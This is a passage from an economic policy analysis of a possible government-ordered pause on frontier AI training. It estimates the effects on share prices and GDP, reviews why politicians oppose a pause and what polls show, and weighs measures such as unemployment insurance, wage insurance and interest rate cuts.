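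Shearing's figure matches the IMF's first layer for 2026 and Furman's estimate for the buildout, so these economists largely agree about investment. Capital Economics and Fitch differ mainly because Fitch assumes that share prices collapse, while Brown lists falling share prices as a separate risk to consumer spending. *Global Macro Research*, from the fund manager Aberdeen Investments, says that a burst AI bubble would cause a US recession, probably one like that of 2001.

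| Estimate | Event assumed | Fall in US shares | Effect on the US economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCluskey | Two-year international pause on training | 27.8%, easing to 17.6% after a year | Not modelled |
| IMF, April | Investors lose faith in AI | 20% | Output 1.5% below baseline |
| Fitch | Share prices collapse | 35% in six months | Output shrinks 0.6% in 2027 |
| Capital Economics | AI investment retreats, demand for AI holds | Treated as a separate risk | Growth about 0.3 points lower |

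The IMF and Fitch scenarios imply similar losses of GDP for a given fall in share prices. Fitch's 0.6% contraction is about 2.9 points worse than the 2.3% growth that the IMF expects for 2027. Dividing each scenario's loss by its fall in share prices gives a loss of 0.075% of GDP for every 1% fall in the IMF's scenario, and 0.083% in Fitch's. At those rates, McCluskey's 27.8% fall would reduce GDP by between 2.1% and 2.3%, or roughly a year of growth. His smaller loss after a year, 17.6%, would reduce GDP by about 1.4%.

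This crude calculation treats a pause like a market reversal, in which investors have found out that customers will not pay enough for AI. During a pause, customers could keep paying for existing models, and Brown's optimism depends on their doing so.

A government might also order a pause when investors were very optimistic, because the most capable models would be both the most frightening and the most valuable. Share prices would have further to fall in that case. On balance, the reversal scenarios probably overstate the harm of a short pause that does not restrict existing models, but nobody has tested this by simulating a pause in a model of the whole economy.

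### How $20 trillion of lost wealth becomes lost spending

A more direct approach is to estimate how much less households would spend after McCluskey's crash. With GDP at $34 trillion, the full loss gives these results at the 2 cents per dollar that Bivens uses and at Bigot and Espic's 2.7 cents:

$20.02 trillion × 0.02 = $400 billion, or 1.2% of GDP.

$20.02 trillion × 0.027 = $541 billion, or 1.6% of GDP.

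The IMF's scenario provides a check, with a 20% fall in share prices reducing American consumption by 1% of GDP. Scaling this up to a 27.8% fall gives 1.4% of GDP, which is between the other two results.

All three estimates are probably too high. Foreign investors, not American households, own a good part of the S&P 500. Bivens puts households' shares at about $40 trillion, and 27.8% of that is $11.1 trillion. Households also take time to change their habits, and in McCluskey's model prices recover part of their loss within a year. The estimates vary a good deal with these assumptions.

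| Loss counted | Size of loss | Lost spending at 2 cents | Lost spending at 2.7 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shareholders, at once | $20.0 trillion | $400 billion (1.2% of GDP) | $541 billion (1.6%) |
| All shareholders, after a year | $12.7 trillion | $254 billion (0.7%) | $343 billion (1.0%) |
| US households, at once | $11.1 trillion | $222 billion (0.7%) | $300 billion (0.9%) |
| US households, after a year | $7.0 trillion | $141 billion (0.4%) | $190 billion (0.6%) |

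Households will probably own more than $40 trillion of shares by 2028, so the last two rows may be somewhat low. But if share prices had risen quickly just before the pause, many families would not yet have started to spend their gains, so they would have less to cut. A first-year effect of 0.5% to 1% of GDP seems a reasonable guess.

That would not cause a recession in an economy growing at 2.3%. Adding 0.3% to 0.6% for lost investment, from the IMF's first layer, brings the total to between 0.8% and 1.6%. This leaves out loan losses and the multiplier, which would deepen the downturn, and lower interest rates and imports, which would soften it. The total is close to the IMF's 1.5%, so growth would be weak and a mild recession quite possible. A deep recession would require a further shock, most likely a credit crisis.

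### What share prices did after 14 September

A small test came on 14 September 2026, when chip makers' shares fell after Amodei's call for pacing. Even after the fall, the main index of chip shares was up nearly 60% for the year, and the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were only about 2% below their record highs, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). Some investors were waiting for evidence, including Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services, who said he would worry if companies cancelled orders or construction deals but wanted to see "something concrete" first.

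Investors can react to a proposal without believing that it will happen. The fall in a share's price is roughly the increase in the chance of a pause multiplied by the loss a pause would cause. Nvidia fell a little over 3% that day, but we can't work out both the change in probability and the expected loss from the price alone. If investors agreed with McCluskey that a pause would cut chip makers' value by 56%, the fall implies that they thought a pause had become about 5 percentage points more likely. If they thought it had become 20 points more likely, they expected it to cut chip makers' value by only about 15%.

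Other news also moved prices. Oil prices and bond yields were rising, and investors thought the Federal Reserve might raise interest rates that week. Trump called the safety threats from AI "a hoax" the same day, which must have made government action look less likely.

The reaction does offer some evidence about who would lose most. Chip makers fell further than the hyperscalers, as McCluskey's model predicts. But Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, while his model predicts that the hyperscalers would lose a third of their value. The rise may reflect the savings on investment that Roytburg pointed to, or investors may have expected nothing stricter than voluntary pacing. Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth told Reuters that believable safety rules would make long-term investment in AI easier to finance, which would also explain a rise.

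No crash followed in the next few weeks. Chip shares fell again in mid-October, along with the bonds of CoreWeave and similar companies, and two Australian data centre firms postponed selling shares to the public. 凤凰网 attributes the falls to higher borrowing costs and doubts about whether AI labs could make money, rather than to talk of a slowdown. So investors can hear calls for slower progress without panicking, though a law that stopped training would be more likely to cause panic.

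### Which features of a pause matter most?

The size of the downturn probably depends most on whether existing models stay in use. In McCluskey's model, AI companies earn $1.52 trillion in 2028 without a pause and about $600 billion less with one. If the pause also shut down existing models, they would lose the whole $1.52 trillion. Businesses that rely on AI would have to change how they work at short notice, and data centres built for running models would stand idle. None of the forecasters modelled a shutdown, but Capital Economics says a recession would be avoided only if demand for AI services stays firm.

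The size of the downturn also depends on how much of AI's near-term value requires new training. McCluskey estimated that the S&P 500 would fall 22.2% if a quarter of that value did, and 31.2% if four-fifths did. A government can't set this share directly, but it could decide whether companies may refine and adapt old models during a pause. Allowing more of this work would reduce the economic loss, though some refinements might add the dangerous abilities that the pause is meant to prevent.

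The length of a pause has little effect on share prices. A one-year pause cuts the S&P 500 by 27.5% and a four-year pause by 29.6%. Investors' expectations about the rules that follow have a larger effect. The index falls by 24.5% if they expect rules that allow 75% of the progress that would occur without regulation, and by 30.3% if they expect rules that allow only 30% of it. Doubling the length of a pause might therefore upset shareholders less than leaving them unsure what rules would follow it.

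These results do not apply to jobs, since contractors could hardly keep idle crews employed for four years. McCluskey also assumes everyone expects significant development to resume in 2030, but investors could not assume this under an open-ended pause like Sanders and Casar's.

The effect of advance warning is harder to estimate, because none of the forecasters varied it. In McCluskey's forecast, governments give only a few months' notice. More notice would do little for shareholders, since share prices would fall when the government announced the pause, not when it began. It could help workers and lenders more, because companies would have time to finish buildings, redesign training sites to run existing models and renegotiate their loans. That would spread the cuts over a longer period, much as Brown expects. But companies could also use the time to rush through one last round of training,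 which might make the pause less useful for safety.

The starting date could also matter. Bank of America analysts expect the five biggest hyperscalers to raise their capital spending from about $795 billion in 2026 to nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, Reuters reports. If spending keeps growing, a later pause would interrupt more of it. But Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall in 2028, according to EconoTimes. A pause that began then would interrupt less spending, but the economy would already be losing some of the support that AI investment provides.

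## Is fear of a downturn what stops politicians from backing a pause?

Fear of a downturn is probably not what stops the best-known opponents of a pause from backing one. Most of them give several reasons, and a guarantee against recession would address only one. Fear of a downturn may matter more to the many members of Congress who have taken no clear position. But they have said little about their reasons, and pollsters have rarely asked voters how much economic loss they would accept for safer AI.

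Fear of a downturn is a binding obstacle if removing it would change politicians' decisions. To use invented figures, suppose 60 of 100 members of Congress who oppose a pause worry about a recession, but 45 of those 60 would oppose it anyway because of China. Even perfect resilience measures would win over at most 15 people. Counting how often politicians mention the economy can therefore overstate how much support those measures would win.

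### What the leading opponents say

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's chief AI adviser until March 2026, has made the economic objection to a pause most plainly. In late 2025 he said that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards", Asianet Newsable reported. By May 2026 he was saying that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (Bove 2026, *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*).

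Sacks based this on a claim that AI supplied 75% of US growth in the first quarter of 2026. Bove gets a similar figure by adding up investment in computing equipment, software and research, which contributed 1.52 percentage points to growth of 2%. But that sum ignores imports. Federal Reserve staff subtracted them and estimated that AI supplied about a third of growth in the same quarter. Some of the fear might therefore shrink if politicians had better figures.

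In the same post Sacks wrote, "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is." If so, a politician might choose the economic argument even if something else mattered more to him, because voters who dislike AI may still want to keep their jobs.

Sacks has given other reasons too. In January he complained that a mass of state AI laws could hold back innovation, and said, "I worry that we could lose the AI race" (Fortune, 2026). In September he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect a company from newer rivals, and of worrying about lawsuits if his company's products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

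Yet Sacks told the companies that he would support a decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and that they should stop asking for anyone else's permission. A voluntary slowdown would cost the economy about as much as a compulsory one of the same size, so someone who mainly feared a recession ought to have objected to both. Sacks may not have expected the companies to slow down, but by September he seemed to care more about who made the decision than about what it would cost.

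Trump's main reasons for not backing a pause are concern about China and disbelief in the warnings about AI. He told reporters in Ireland that people who warned about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The next day he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

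Apart from the "Golden Goose", Trump came closest to an economic argument by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (quoted in Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He seems to have meant the question as evidence that the warnings were a hoax. The losses he described would also fall on AI companies, and unemployment insurance wouldn't cover those.

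Nonetheless, in June 2026 his administration banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. A brief ban on two products does little economic harm, so this doesn't show that the White House would risk a recession. It does suggest that officials will act against a danger they believe in, but resilience measures can't convince them that the danger is real.

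Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also thinks people exaggerate the risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by contrast, has told the AI labs that "we cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October, Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed a "systemic" risk to the economy (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). Treasury secretaries have good reason to reassure investors, but if Bessent meant what he said, he would find it hard to argue that a pause would bring down the economy.

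| Reason for opposing a pause | Who gives it | Could resilience measures answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| It would cause a recession or cost growth | Sacks, and Trump in part | Yes, if he believed they would work |
| Authoritarian rivals would gain | Trump, Sacks, Amodei | No |
| The danger is not real, or people exaggerate it | Trump, Sacks, Huang | No |
| Companies should restrain themselves | Sacks, Bessent | No |
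| A pause is not feasible | Amodei | Hardly |

On this evidence, all of these men would still have a reason to oppose a pause even with resilience measures in place. The measures might do more to persuade politicians who accept the danger is real and hesitate only over the economic cost. It is hard to tell how many such politicians there are. Garekar describes congressional leaders as saying something should be done but lacking firm plans or the will to regulate.

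Some politicians are already willing to give up AI investment. Superville and Tang report that both Republicans and Democrats have been distancing themselves from data centres while residents complain about electricity bills, water and lost farmland. Data centre construction employs more Americans per dollar than any other part of AI investment, so if economic fear were decisive, it should be the hardest part for politicians to oppose. But cancelling a single site does no visible damage to the national economy, so opposing one takes less courage than voting for a pause.

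### Lobbying and enforcement

The AI industry lobbies out of fear of lost profits rather than fear of a recession. Alex Bores, one of the New York legislators who in September asked the companies to slow down, was a top target of the industry in his failed campaign for Congress, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). Other politicians could reasonably conclude that supporting strict AI laws will bring them well-funded opponents.

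Better unemployment insurance wouldn't reduce what a pause would cost an AI company or its shareholders, so they would have just as much reason to spend money opposing it. But it could weaken the economic argument they make to everyone else. Bove writes that near the end of his time in office, Sacks met technology leaders and lawmakers and attacked efforts to slow AI for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth". Lawmakers would find this warning less alarming if they had already arranged to protect their constituents' incomes.

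Doubts about enforcement are harder to answer. A government can inspect large data centres at home, but it can't easily tell whether a rival is training a model in secret. The June ban on Anthropic's models relied on export control law because the United States has no law specifically on AI safety. That ban applied to finished models, whereas a pause would have to be enforced on work that companies do out of public view, including work in China if the pause were international.

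*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that rival countries could agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. The more harm governments expect from uncontrolled AI, the more they have to gain from stopping together. Economic preparation might help slightly, since a country that expects a mild downturn has less reason to break the agreement. But measures such as unemployment insurance would do little to deter a government that breaks it to gain military superiority.

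### What pollsters have asked

Americans seem to want AI to slow down, so public opposition to a pause is probably not what stops politicians. An AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press). Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

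Those answers mention no cost. Nor do they mention a law, so someone could choose "too fast" while opposing every bill in Congress.

Questions about a pause itself get similar results. In the summer of 2025, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a proposal from "some experts" that developers pause work on AI that could do most tasks better than people. The pause would last until there was stronger regulation. 67% were in favour, 16% against and 17% unsure, according to its *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025). Only 36% were strongly in favour, and the question again mentioned no cost.

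The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. In a 2023 YouGov poll, about 60% of Americans supported the six-month pause that the letter called for. Politicians have thus had majority support for a pause, at least in polls, for more than three years.

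Support for a pause looks weaker when people can choose a milder option. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of the 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 preferred measures to make AI safe to use over an outright ban or no rules. In a September poll for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A politician who reads these polls could support slower development and feel that he was following public opinion.

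Several pollsters have named a price for safety, but it was usually slower progress or a lost lead over China.

| Poll | Choice | Result | Cost named |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | "Too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64% "too fast" | None |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | For or against a temporary pause | 67% for | None |
| Gallup, 2025 | Government rules for AI safety and data security | 80% for | Slower AI development |
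| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful | Possibly falling behind |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter AI rules | Majority for | Possibly losing the lead to China |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Stricter AI rules | Majority for | American companies less competitive |

The Gallup result, which the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) includes in a summary of AI polls, is less impressive than it looks. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so slower development would be a benefit to them rather than a sacrifice.

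The questions about China are a better test, because many voters care about staying ahead. Change Research found majority support for keeping America's lead, but most voters put safety first when they had to choose. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats, but more of them supported it than opposed it, even at the risk of losing the lead. The Fox News question also set caution against rivalry, and Balara (2025) reports that majorities in every group urged caution. Voters therefore seem less persuaded than Trump by his favourite objection, that America could lose its lead.

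None of these questions mentions a recession, lost jobs or smaller savings. The one about competitiveness comes closest, but people may have pictured lower profits at Google rather than losing their own jobs. So a politician can't learn from these polls how voters would react to a pause that put people out of work.

A survey experiment could test whether fear of a downturn stops politicians from backing a pause. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a suitable method, a conjoint experiment, where people choose between two imaginary proposals whose features vary at random. In that study, the features included whether a regulation aimed to strengthen people's safety or innovation, and whether it applied nationally or internationally. Researchers could add an expected rise in unemployment, and then vary whether the government had promised more generous unemployment insurance. The drop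 in support caused by the expected job losses would measure economic fear, and the support regained through the promise would measure how much political support resilience measures could bring.

For now, the AP-NORC poll is a rough guide to what voters value. About eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important aim of government policy, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also gave economic growth that importance, but slightly under half did so for competing with China. Voters who rank workers that highly might well turn against a pause that cost many jobs, but they also see AI as a threat to jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on his motorway day and night.

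Voters may also care too little about AI to stand by a politician in a recession. In the September survey that Gold reports, half of 1,502 registered voters said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last in importance among 13 issues. If unemployment rose after a senator voted for a popular pause, voters who had agreed with that vote could still vote the senator out. This is probably the most realistic form of economic fear, and a poll taken before a pause can't easily rule it out.

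### Sanders's answer on recession

Fear of a downturn has not stopped Bernie Sanders from wanting to halt AI data centres. *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (Tangermann, 2026) discusses a podcast in which an interviewer asked him whether he knew that stopping all AI data centres tomorrow would cause an immediate recession. Sanders replied that the companies "should have thought about that" before putting so much money into a technology that their own leaders call dangerous. He said he was well aware that AI significantly affected the economy.

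Sanders more or less accepted the question's premise and blamed the companies. He could have pointed out that the question described something much harsher than either of his bills, neither of which would switch off the data centres already running, or cited economists who expect a much smaller effect.

Sanders's answer shows that at least one leading supporter would back strict limits whether or not the government had prepared for a downturn. But the people hurt by a recession would mostly not be the ones who made the investments. An electrician laid off from a building site didn't decide how much Microsoft should borrow, and Sanders has spent his career defending people like that. Resilience measures wouldn't change his vote, but they would let him give a better answer when asked about a downturn.

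Sanders is also a poor guide to how a nervous colleague might behave. He, Warren and Slotkin, the three senators who have called for a pause, all won six-year terms in 2024 and don't face voters again until 2030, by which time a short recession would probably be over. House members are never more than two years from the next election. Abdul El-Sayed backed a pause less than two months before an election, so the risk doesn't deter everyone, but he was a candidate and had no vote in Congress.

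### If the crash comes first

Investors might end the AI boom before any government orders a pause, and politicians would then no longer have to fear causing the crash. In Tech Policy Press' *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026), Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, describes a crash as a significant opportunity to reform the technology sector. He wants lawmakers to prepare now because policies written hurriedly in a crisis are likely to be inadequate. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, West (2026) likewise urged Congress to intervene before a crisis and to stop an industry bailout that West thought was arguably already under way.

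A crash could weaken AI companies politically. They would have less money for campaigns against candidates like Bores, and their executives would be busy trying to keep their companies in business. Artists, environmentalists and privacy campaigners, who already have grievances against the industry, could press for limits together.

A crash confined to AI would help pause campaigners much more than a general recession. In a deep recession, campaign groups lose donations, and people who have lost their jobs have more urgent worries. AI safety groups might suffer more than most, because many of their donors hold wealth that rises and falls with AI shares. Politicians would also still have an economic objection to a pause, because a government facing high unemployment would want investment of any kind and would fear that a pause could prevent a recovery.

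Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects a crash to damage the case for safety rules in particular. In *Bubble Politics*, he argues that experts on frontier AI have earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than others expected. If share prices collapse, policymakers may conclude that the experts were wrong and take the danger less seriously, even if the models keep improving and the danger remains. He thinks the models probably would keep improving, since companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing capacity.

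Yglesias observes that, in financial terms, people who fear AI and people who are most excited about it make the same forecast, that AI will become extremely powerful. He says the investment advice he has had from people who fear AI was mostly to buy, including shares in Nvidia. A crash would seem to prove both groups wrong.

Ramzanali and Leicht disagree less than they appear to. Ramzanali is thinking about reform of the technology sector, most of which doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, while Leicht is concerned for policies to prevent catastrophe, which do depend on it. Leicht also expects a crash to make anti-AI populism more attractive and lead to crackdowns from both the left and the right. Both could be right if a crash led to tighter limits on data centres, stronger liability and more protection for workers, but made a pause on training seem unnecessary because the danger seemed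 to have passed.

A fall in share prices could make warnings about superintelligence more or less credible, depending on its cause. The warnings would sound foolish if customers had stopped paying for AI because it no longer improved, but prescient if the fall followed a serious accident.

### What followed the share falls of late 2026

The falls in share prices in November and December 2026 are a first, weak test of these views. In November, investors sold AI shares after voters in both parties backed limits on data centres, so the votes can't be an example of a crash creating an opening for reform. Other news may also have mattered, as Tangermann blames a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive for a plunge in the company's shares that pulled down the whole market.

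The largest companies did not obviously become weaker, and Anthropic can still afford lobbyists. It completed a record public share sale, although this failed to lift investors' mood, according to 汇通财经's *随着AI泡沫担忧加剧，美财长警示美联储过度紧缩或重创经济* (2026).

The fall in AI shares didn't make the administration reconsider its AI policy either, as far as its public statements show. On 22 November Bessent warned that the Federal Reserve could hurt the economy if it kept tightening monetary policy, 汇通财经 reports. A month earlier he had dismissed fears about the boom. His warning was about interest rates rather than AI, and a government that responds to falling AI shares by asking for lower interest rates is trying to support the economy without giving up the boom.

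Leicht's prediction hasn't come true so far either. He wrote *Bubble Politics* soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, when policymakers were asking whether the model was a flop. He thought then that the political left didn't believe in rapid progress towards transformative AI. By late 2026 Sanders and Warren were both warning about advanced AI, and they kept doing so as share prices fell. The investors who sold in early December doubted that AI sales would cover the cost of the infrastructure, which is different from doubting that the models were still improving.

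But these were sharp falls over a few days, not the collapse that Leicht or Ramzanali had in mind. Policymakers have had only weeks to reconsider, and mass unemployment hasn't followed. Tangermann reports that the former financial regulator Gary Gensler thinks a retreat in AI investment is inevitable, and that "the only question is if it's a soft recession or something more dramatic". A recession would be a much stronger test of both views.

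Slotkin called for a pause two days after the market fell on 4 December, but there is no sign that the fall prompted her. She argued from national security, which suggests that she thought the main objection she had to answer was rivalry with China rather than the economy.

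## Which measures could soften the downturn?

A government could soften the downturn after a pause mostly with existing tools, such as unemployment insurance and interest rate cuts. Most people who have recently proposed improving these tools were preparing for a crash in AI shares or the loss of jobs to AI, rather than for a pause. Most of the measures would still help, because people who lose their jobs need an income whatever the cause. A pause would be easier to prepare for than a crash in one respect, because the government would choose the date.

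The measures protect different things and work at very different speeds.

| Measure | What it mainly protects | How soon it works | Must it exist before the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful pause terms | Investment and share prices | When investors read them | Yes, in the pause law |
| Unemployment insurance, food aid, Medicaid | Household spending | Within weeks | Yes |
| Short-time work and wage insurance | Jobs and wages | Weeks to months | Yes |
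| Interest rate cuts | Share prices, borrowing, house building | At once in markets, a year or more for jobs | The power exists |
| Central-bank lending | Credit to firms outside AI | Within days | The power exists, with limits |
| Limits on AI debt | Banks and insurers | Only over years | Yes |
| Public investment | Builders and engineers | Months to years | The plans should |
| Emergency stimulus | Household spending and state budgets | Weeks, once Congress has acted | No, but a draft helps |

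None of these would do much for chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea, or bring back productivity gains that a pause had postponed.

### A pause that does less damage to begin with

The pause law should clearly allow companies to keep selling their existing models, a measure that costs the government nothing. The Sanders-Casar bill leaves some doubt about this, because its definition of superintelligence might cover products already on sale.

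In the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. That may well be right for safety, but anyone lending money for a data centre that runs models would have to allow for the chance that a regulator withdraws them. Amodei would limit the power to four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others). A pause law with a similarly short list would worry lenders less than a general power.

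Advance notice gives companies time to finish buildings and renegotiate loans, but they might also use it to rush through more training. A law could reduce that risk by immediately freezing training at its current scale and imposing the full pause six months later. Companies could use the six months to convert training sites for running models, but not to train anything larger.

The terms should also be the same for every company. In its June 2026 policy framework on AI and work, Anthropic says that any rules on the pace of job losses should apply equally to all companies. But an American law can't protect American companies from rivals abroad.

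### Unemployment insurance and the state of US buffers

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's lost wages for a limited time. Because people who get it keep paying rent and buying groceries, it also protects the jobs of building caretakers and shop assistants. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends a stronger safety net to reduce the harm of losing a job "for any reason". Such a safety net is well suited to a pause because it would cover workers who lost their jobs as a result, without any change to the rules.

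The American system is uneven, however, because states largely run it and decide how much to pay and for how long. On 23 October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, unveiled the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would set national minimums. Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits, and the federal government would pay the full cost of extra weeks when unemployment was high. Elizabeth Warren, who also backs a pause, is a co-sponsor. Wyden presents the bill as preparation for job losses from AI and says the system "needs to be updated before the next economic crisis".

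*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. That threshold suits a deep recession better than a pause. At the ratio in Furman's simulation (0.3 points of unemployment for 0.6% of GDP), the IMF's 1.5% loss of output would raise unemployment by about 0.75 points. If unemployment started at 4.5%, it would rise to about 5.25%, and workers would not get the full 52 weeks.

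A trigger based on the rise in unemployment would work better than one based on its level. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed paying households once the three-month average unemployment rate had risen half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Congress could also tie extra benefits to the pause itself, so that they began the day training stopped, without waiting for unemployment data.

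Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* also recommends national unemployment insurance with automatic triggers. Third Way is a centrist think tank that wants America to win the AI race, which shows that people can support better benefits without supporting a pause.

One of the triggers for extra weeks of unemployment benefits under current law counts only people who are already claiming. If many unemployed people don't claim, the count stays low and the extra weeks don't start. This may be a problem now. Claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* by Equitable Growth, a Washington research centre that studies inequality. In a September 2026 analysis, Equitable Growth lists the people the system tends to leave out: gig workers, the self-employed, new entrants to the labour market and many part-timers. After a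 pause, these could include a self-employed electrician or a graduate whose job offer from an AI company was withdrawn.

Other buffers have become weaker. The Republican tax and spending law of 2025 cut food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Both are automatic stabilisers, because more people qualify for them when incomes fall. The Economic Policy Institute's *The next recession*, published for an event in November 2026, warns that the economy is running on "just one engine", the AI buildout.

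Work requirements can make safety-net programs worsen a downturn instead of softening it. In *After the AI Crash*, a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2026) points out that food stamps, Medicaid, public housing and cash welfare all require at least some recipients to prove that they work a minimum amount. People who lose their jobs can therefore lose food aid as well, just when their spending matters most to the economy. States can ask for waivers for areas with especially high unemployment, but Ramzanali expects an AI crash to hit particular occupations rather than particular places, so the waivers might not help. He wants Congress to remove the requirements after a crash. For a pause, Congress could suspend them in advance.

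People who lose their jobs often lose their health insurance too, which the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) calls the main obstacle to helping the long-term unemployed. They can keep their former employer's plan if they pay the employer's share of the cost as well as their own, or they can buy a private plan, but unemployment benefits spent on premiums do little to support local shops.

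With these gaps, the loss could exceed the IMF's 1.5%, which assumes that automatic stabilisers work.

Fixing unemployment insurance would take time. Wyden's bill would give states until January 2028 to adopt the 26-week minimum, and the pause in McCluskey's scenario begins that same month. Old computer systems also delay payments, and states struggled to keep up when weekly claims rose from 2 million to 30 million in the spring of 2020. A pause would produce far fewer claims, but Ramzanali's advice to modernise the systems now would still be sensible.

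Unemployment insurance could not replace all the lost spending. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a 0.75-point rise in unemployment would put about 1.3 million more out of work. If each of them drew $500 a week for a year, the benefits would total $34 billion, compared with about $510 billion for a loss of 1.5% of GDP. The difference is so large because much of the drop in spending would come from shareholders who still had their jobs. Better benefits would protect the people whom a pause hurt most, but they would not prevent a recession.

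### Keeping jobs and changing jobs

A short-time work scheme lets employers cut workers' hours instead of laying them off, and uses public funds to replace part of the lost pay. For example, a contractor with ten electricians and enough work for eight could keep all ten on four days a week instead of laying off two. Germany's scheme, Kurzarbeit, helped it avoid a rise in unemployment during the 2008 financial crisis, according to AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*. Wyden's bill also has a section on short-time compensation.

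This measure would suit a short pause with a fixed end. In an open-ended pause, it could keep electricians waiting for work that never returns while house builders search for staff.

Wage insurance, by contrast, helps people move to new jobs. When a worker takes a job at lower pay, it covers part of the difference, usually for a limited time. Suppose an electrician who earned $100,000 a year on data centres moves to house building for $70,000. A scheme that covered half the difference would pay $15,000 a year. Many workers would probably need this, because data centre builders can afford high wages. Wage insurance doesn't help people who can't find a job, so it would help more in the recovery than in the first months of a pause. Third Way wants a federal scheme for older workers. Amodei also recommends wage insurance, together with tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs.

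In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, written for the Washington think tank Brookings, the economist Robert Litan sets out a costed plan to protect workers from labour-market disruption caused by AI. Any such plan would have to specify whether it covers workers who lose their jobs because AI development has stopped. If eligibility depended on AI having taken the job, the plan would pay those workers nothing.

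The United States has had trouble with aid that depends on why a worker lost their job. It set up Trade Adjustment Assistance more than 60 years ago for workers who lost their jobs to trade, and they had to show that trade was to blame. The programme failed to reach many of them, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). A laid-off electrician could hardly prove whether a pause, high interest rates or weak AI sales had ended a project, so a scheme that didn't require proof of the cause would reach more people.

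Solon, a Hudson Institute fellow, and Gramm, a former Republican senator, go much further, arguing that past programmes to ease people from old jobs into new ones did little for those people and raised costs for everyone else, and that safety nets could leave millions idle. This seems a fair criticism of much retraining, but it is less convincing about unemployment insurance. During the pandemic, Congress added first $600 and later $300 to weekly benefits, and Ramzanali cites research finding that the expansion stabilised household finances while doing little to discourage work. But the pandemic was an unusual test, because many employers were closed and there was less work to refuse.

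A pause could also speed up job losses from existing AI. AI Frontiers reports research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession, when employers are looking for savings. If existing models stayed in use, as they should to protect the economy, employers in a slump would have plenty of tools for replacing staff.

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies for AI's effects on work into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Its "brakes" slow the automation of jobs. In 2025, for example, Illinois prohibited using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. A pause on training would instead slow the development of AI, but limits on automation might complement it if a recession made layoffs more tempting.

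The "buffers", such as unemployment insurance, are the closest to resilience measures. "Steers" influence the choices of workers and employers, for instance by drawing more young people into nursing or the building trades, and would take years to have much effect. "Shifts" are deeper changes, such as a shorter working week or a public fund that owns shares in AI companies. These would come too late for a downturn that might last a year or two.

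### Interest rates and emergency lending

The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates on the day a pause began, without waiting for Congress. Lower rates support share prices by making future profits worth more today, and later they encourage house building and other investment. No other measure acts so directly on share prices after they have fallen. But the IMF's and Fitch's estimates of the damage already account for ordinary rate cuts.

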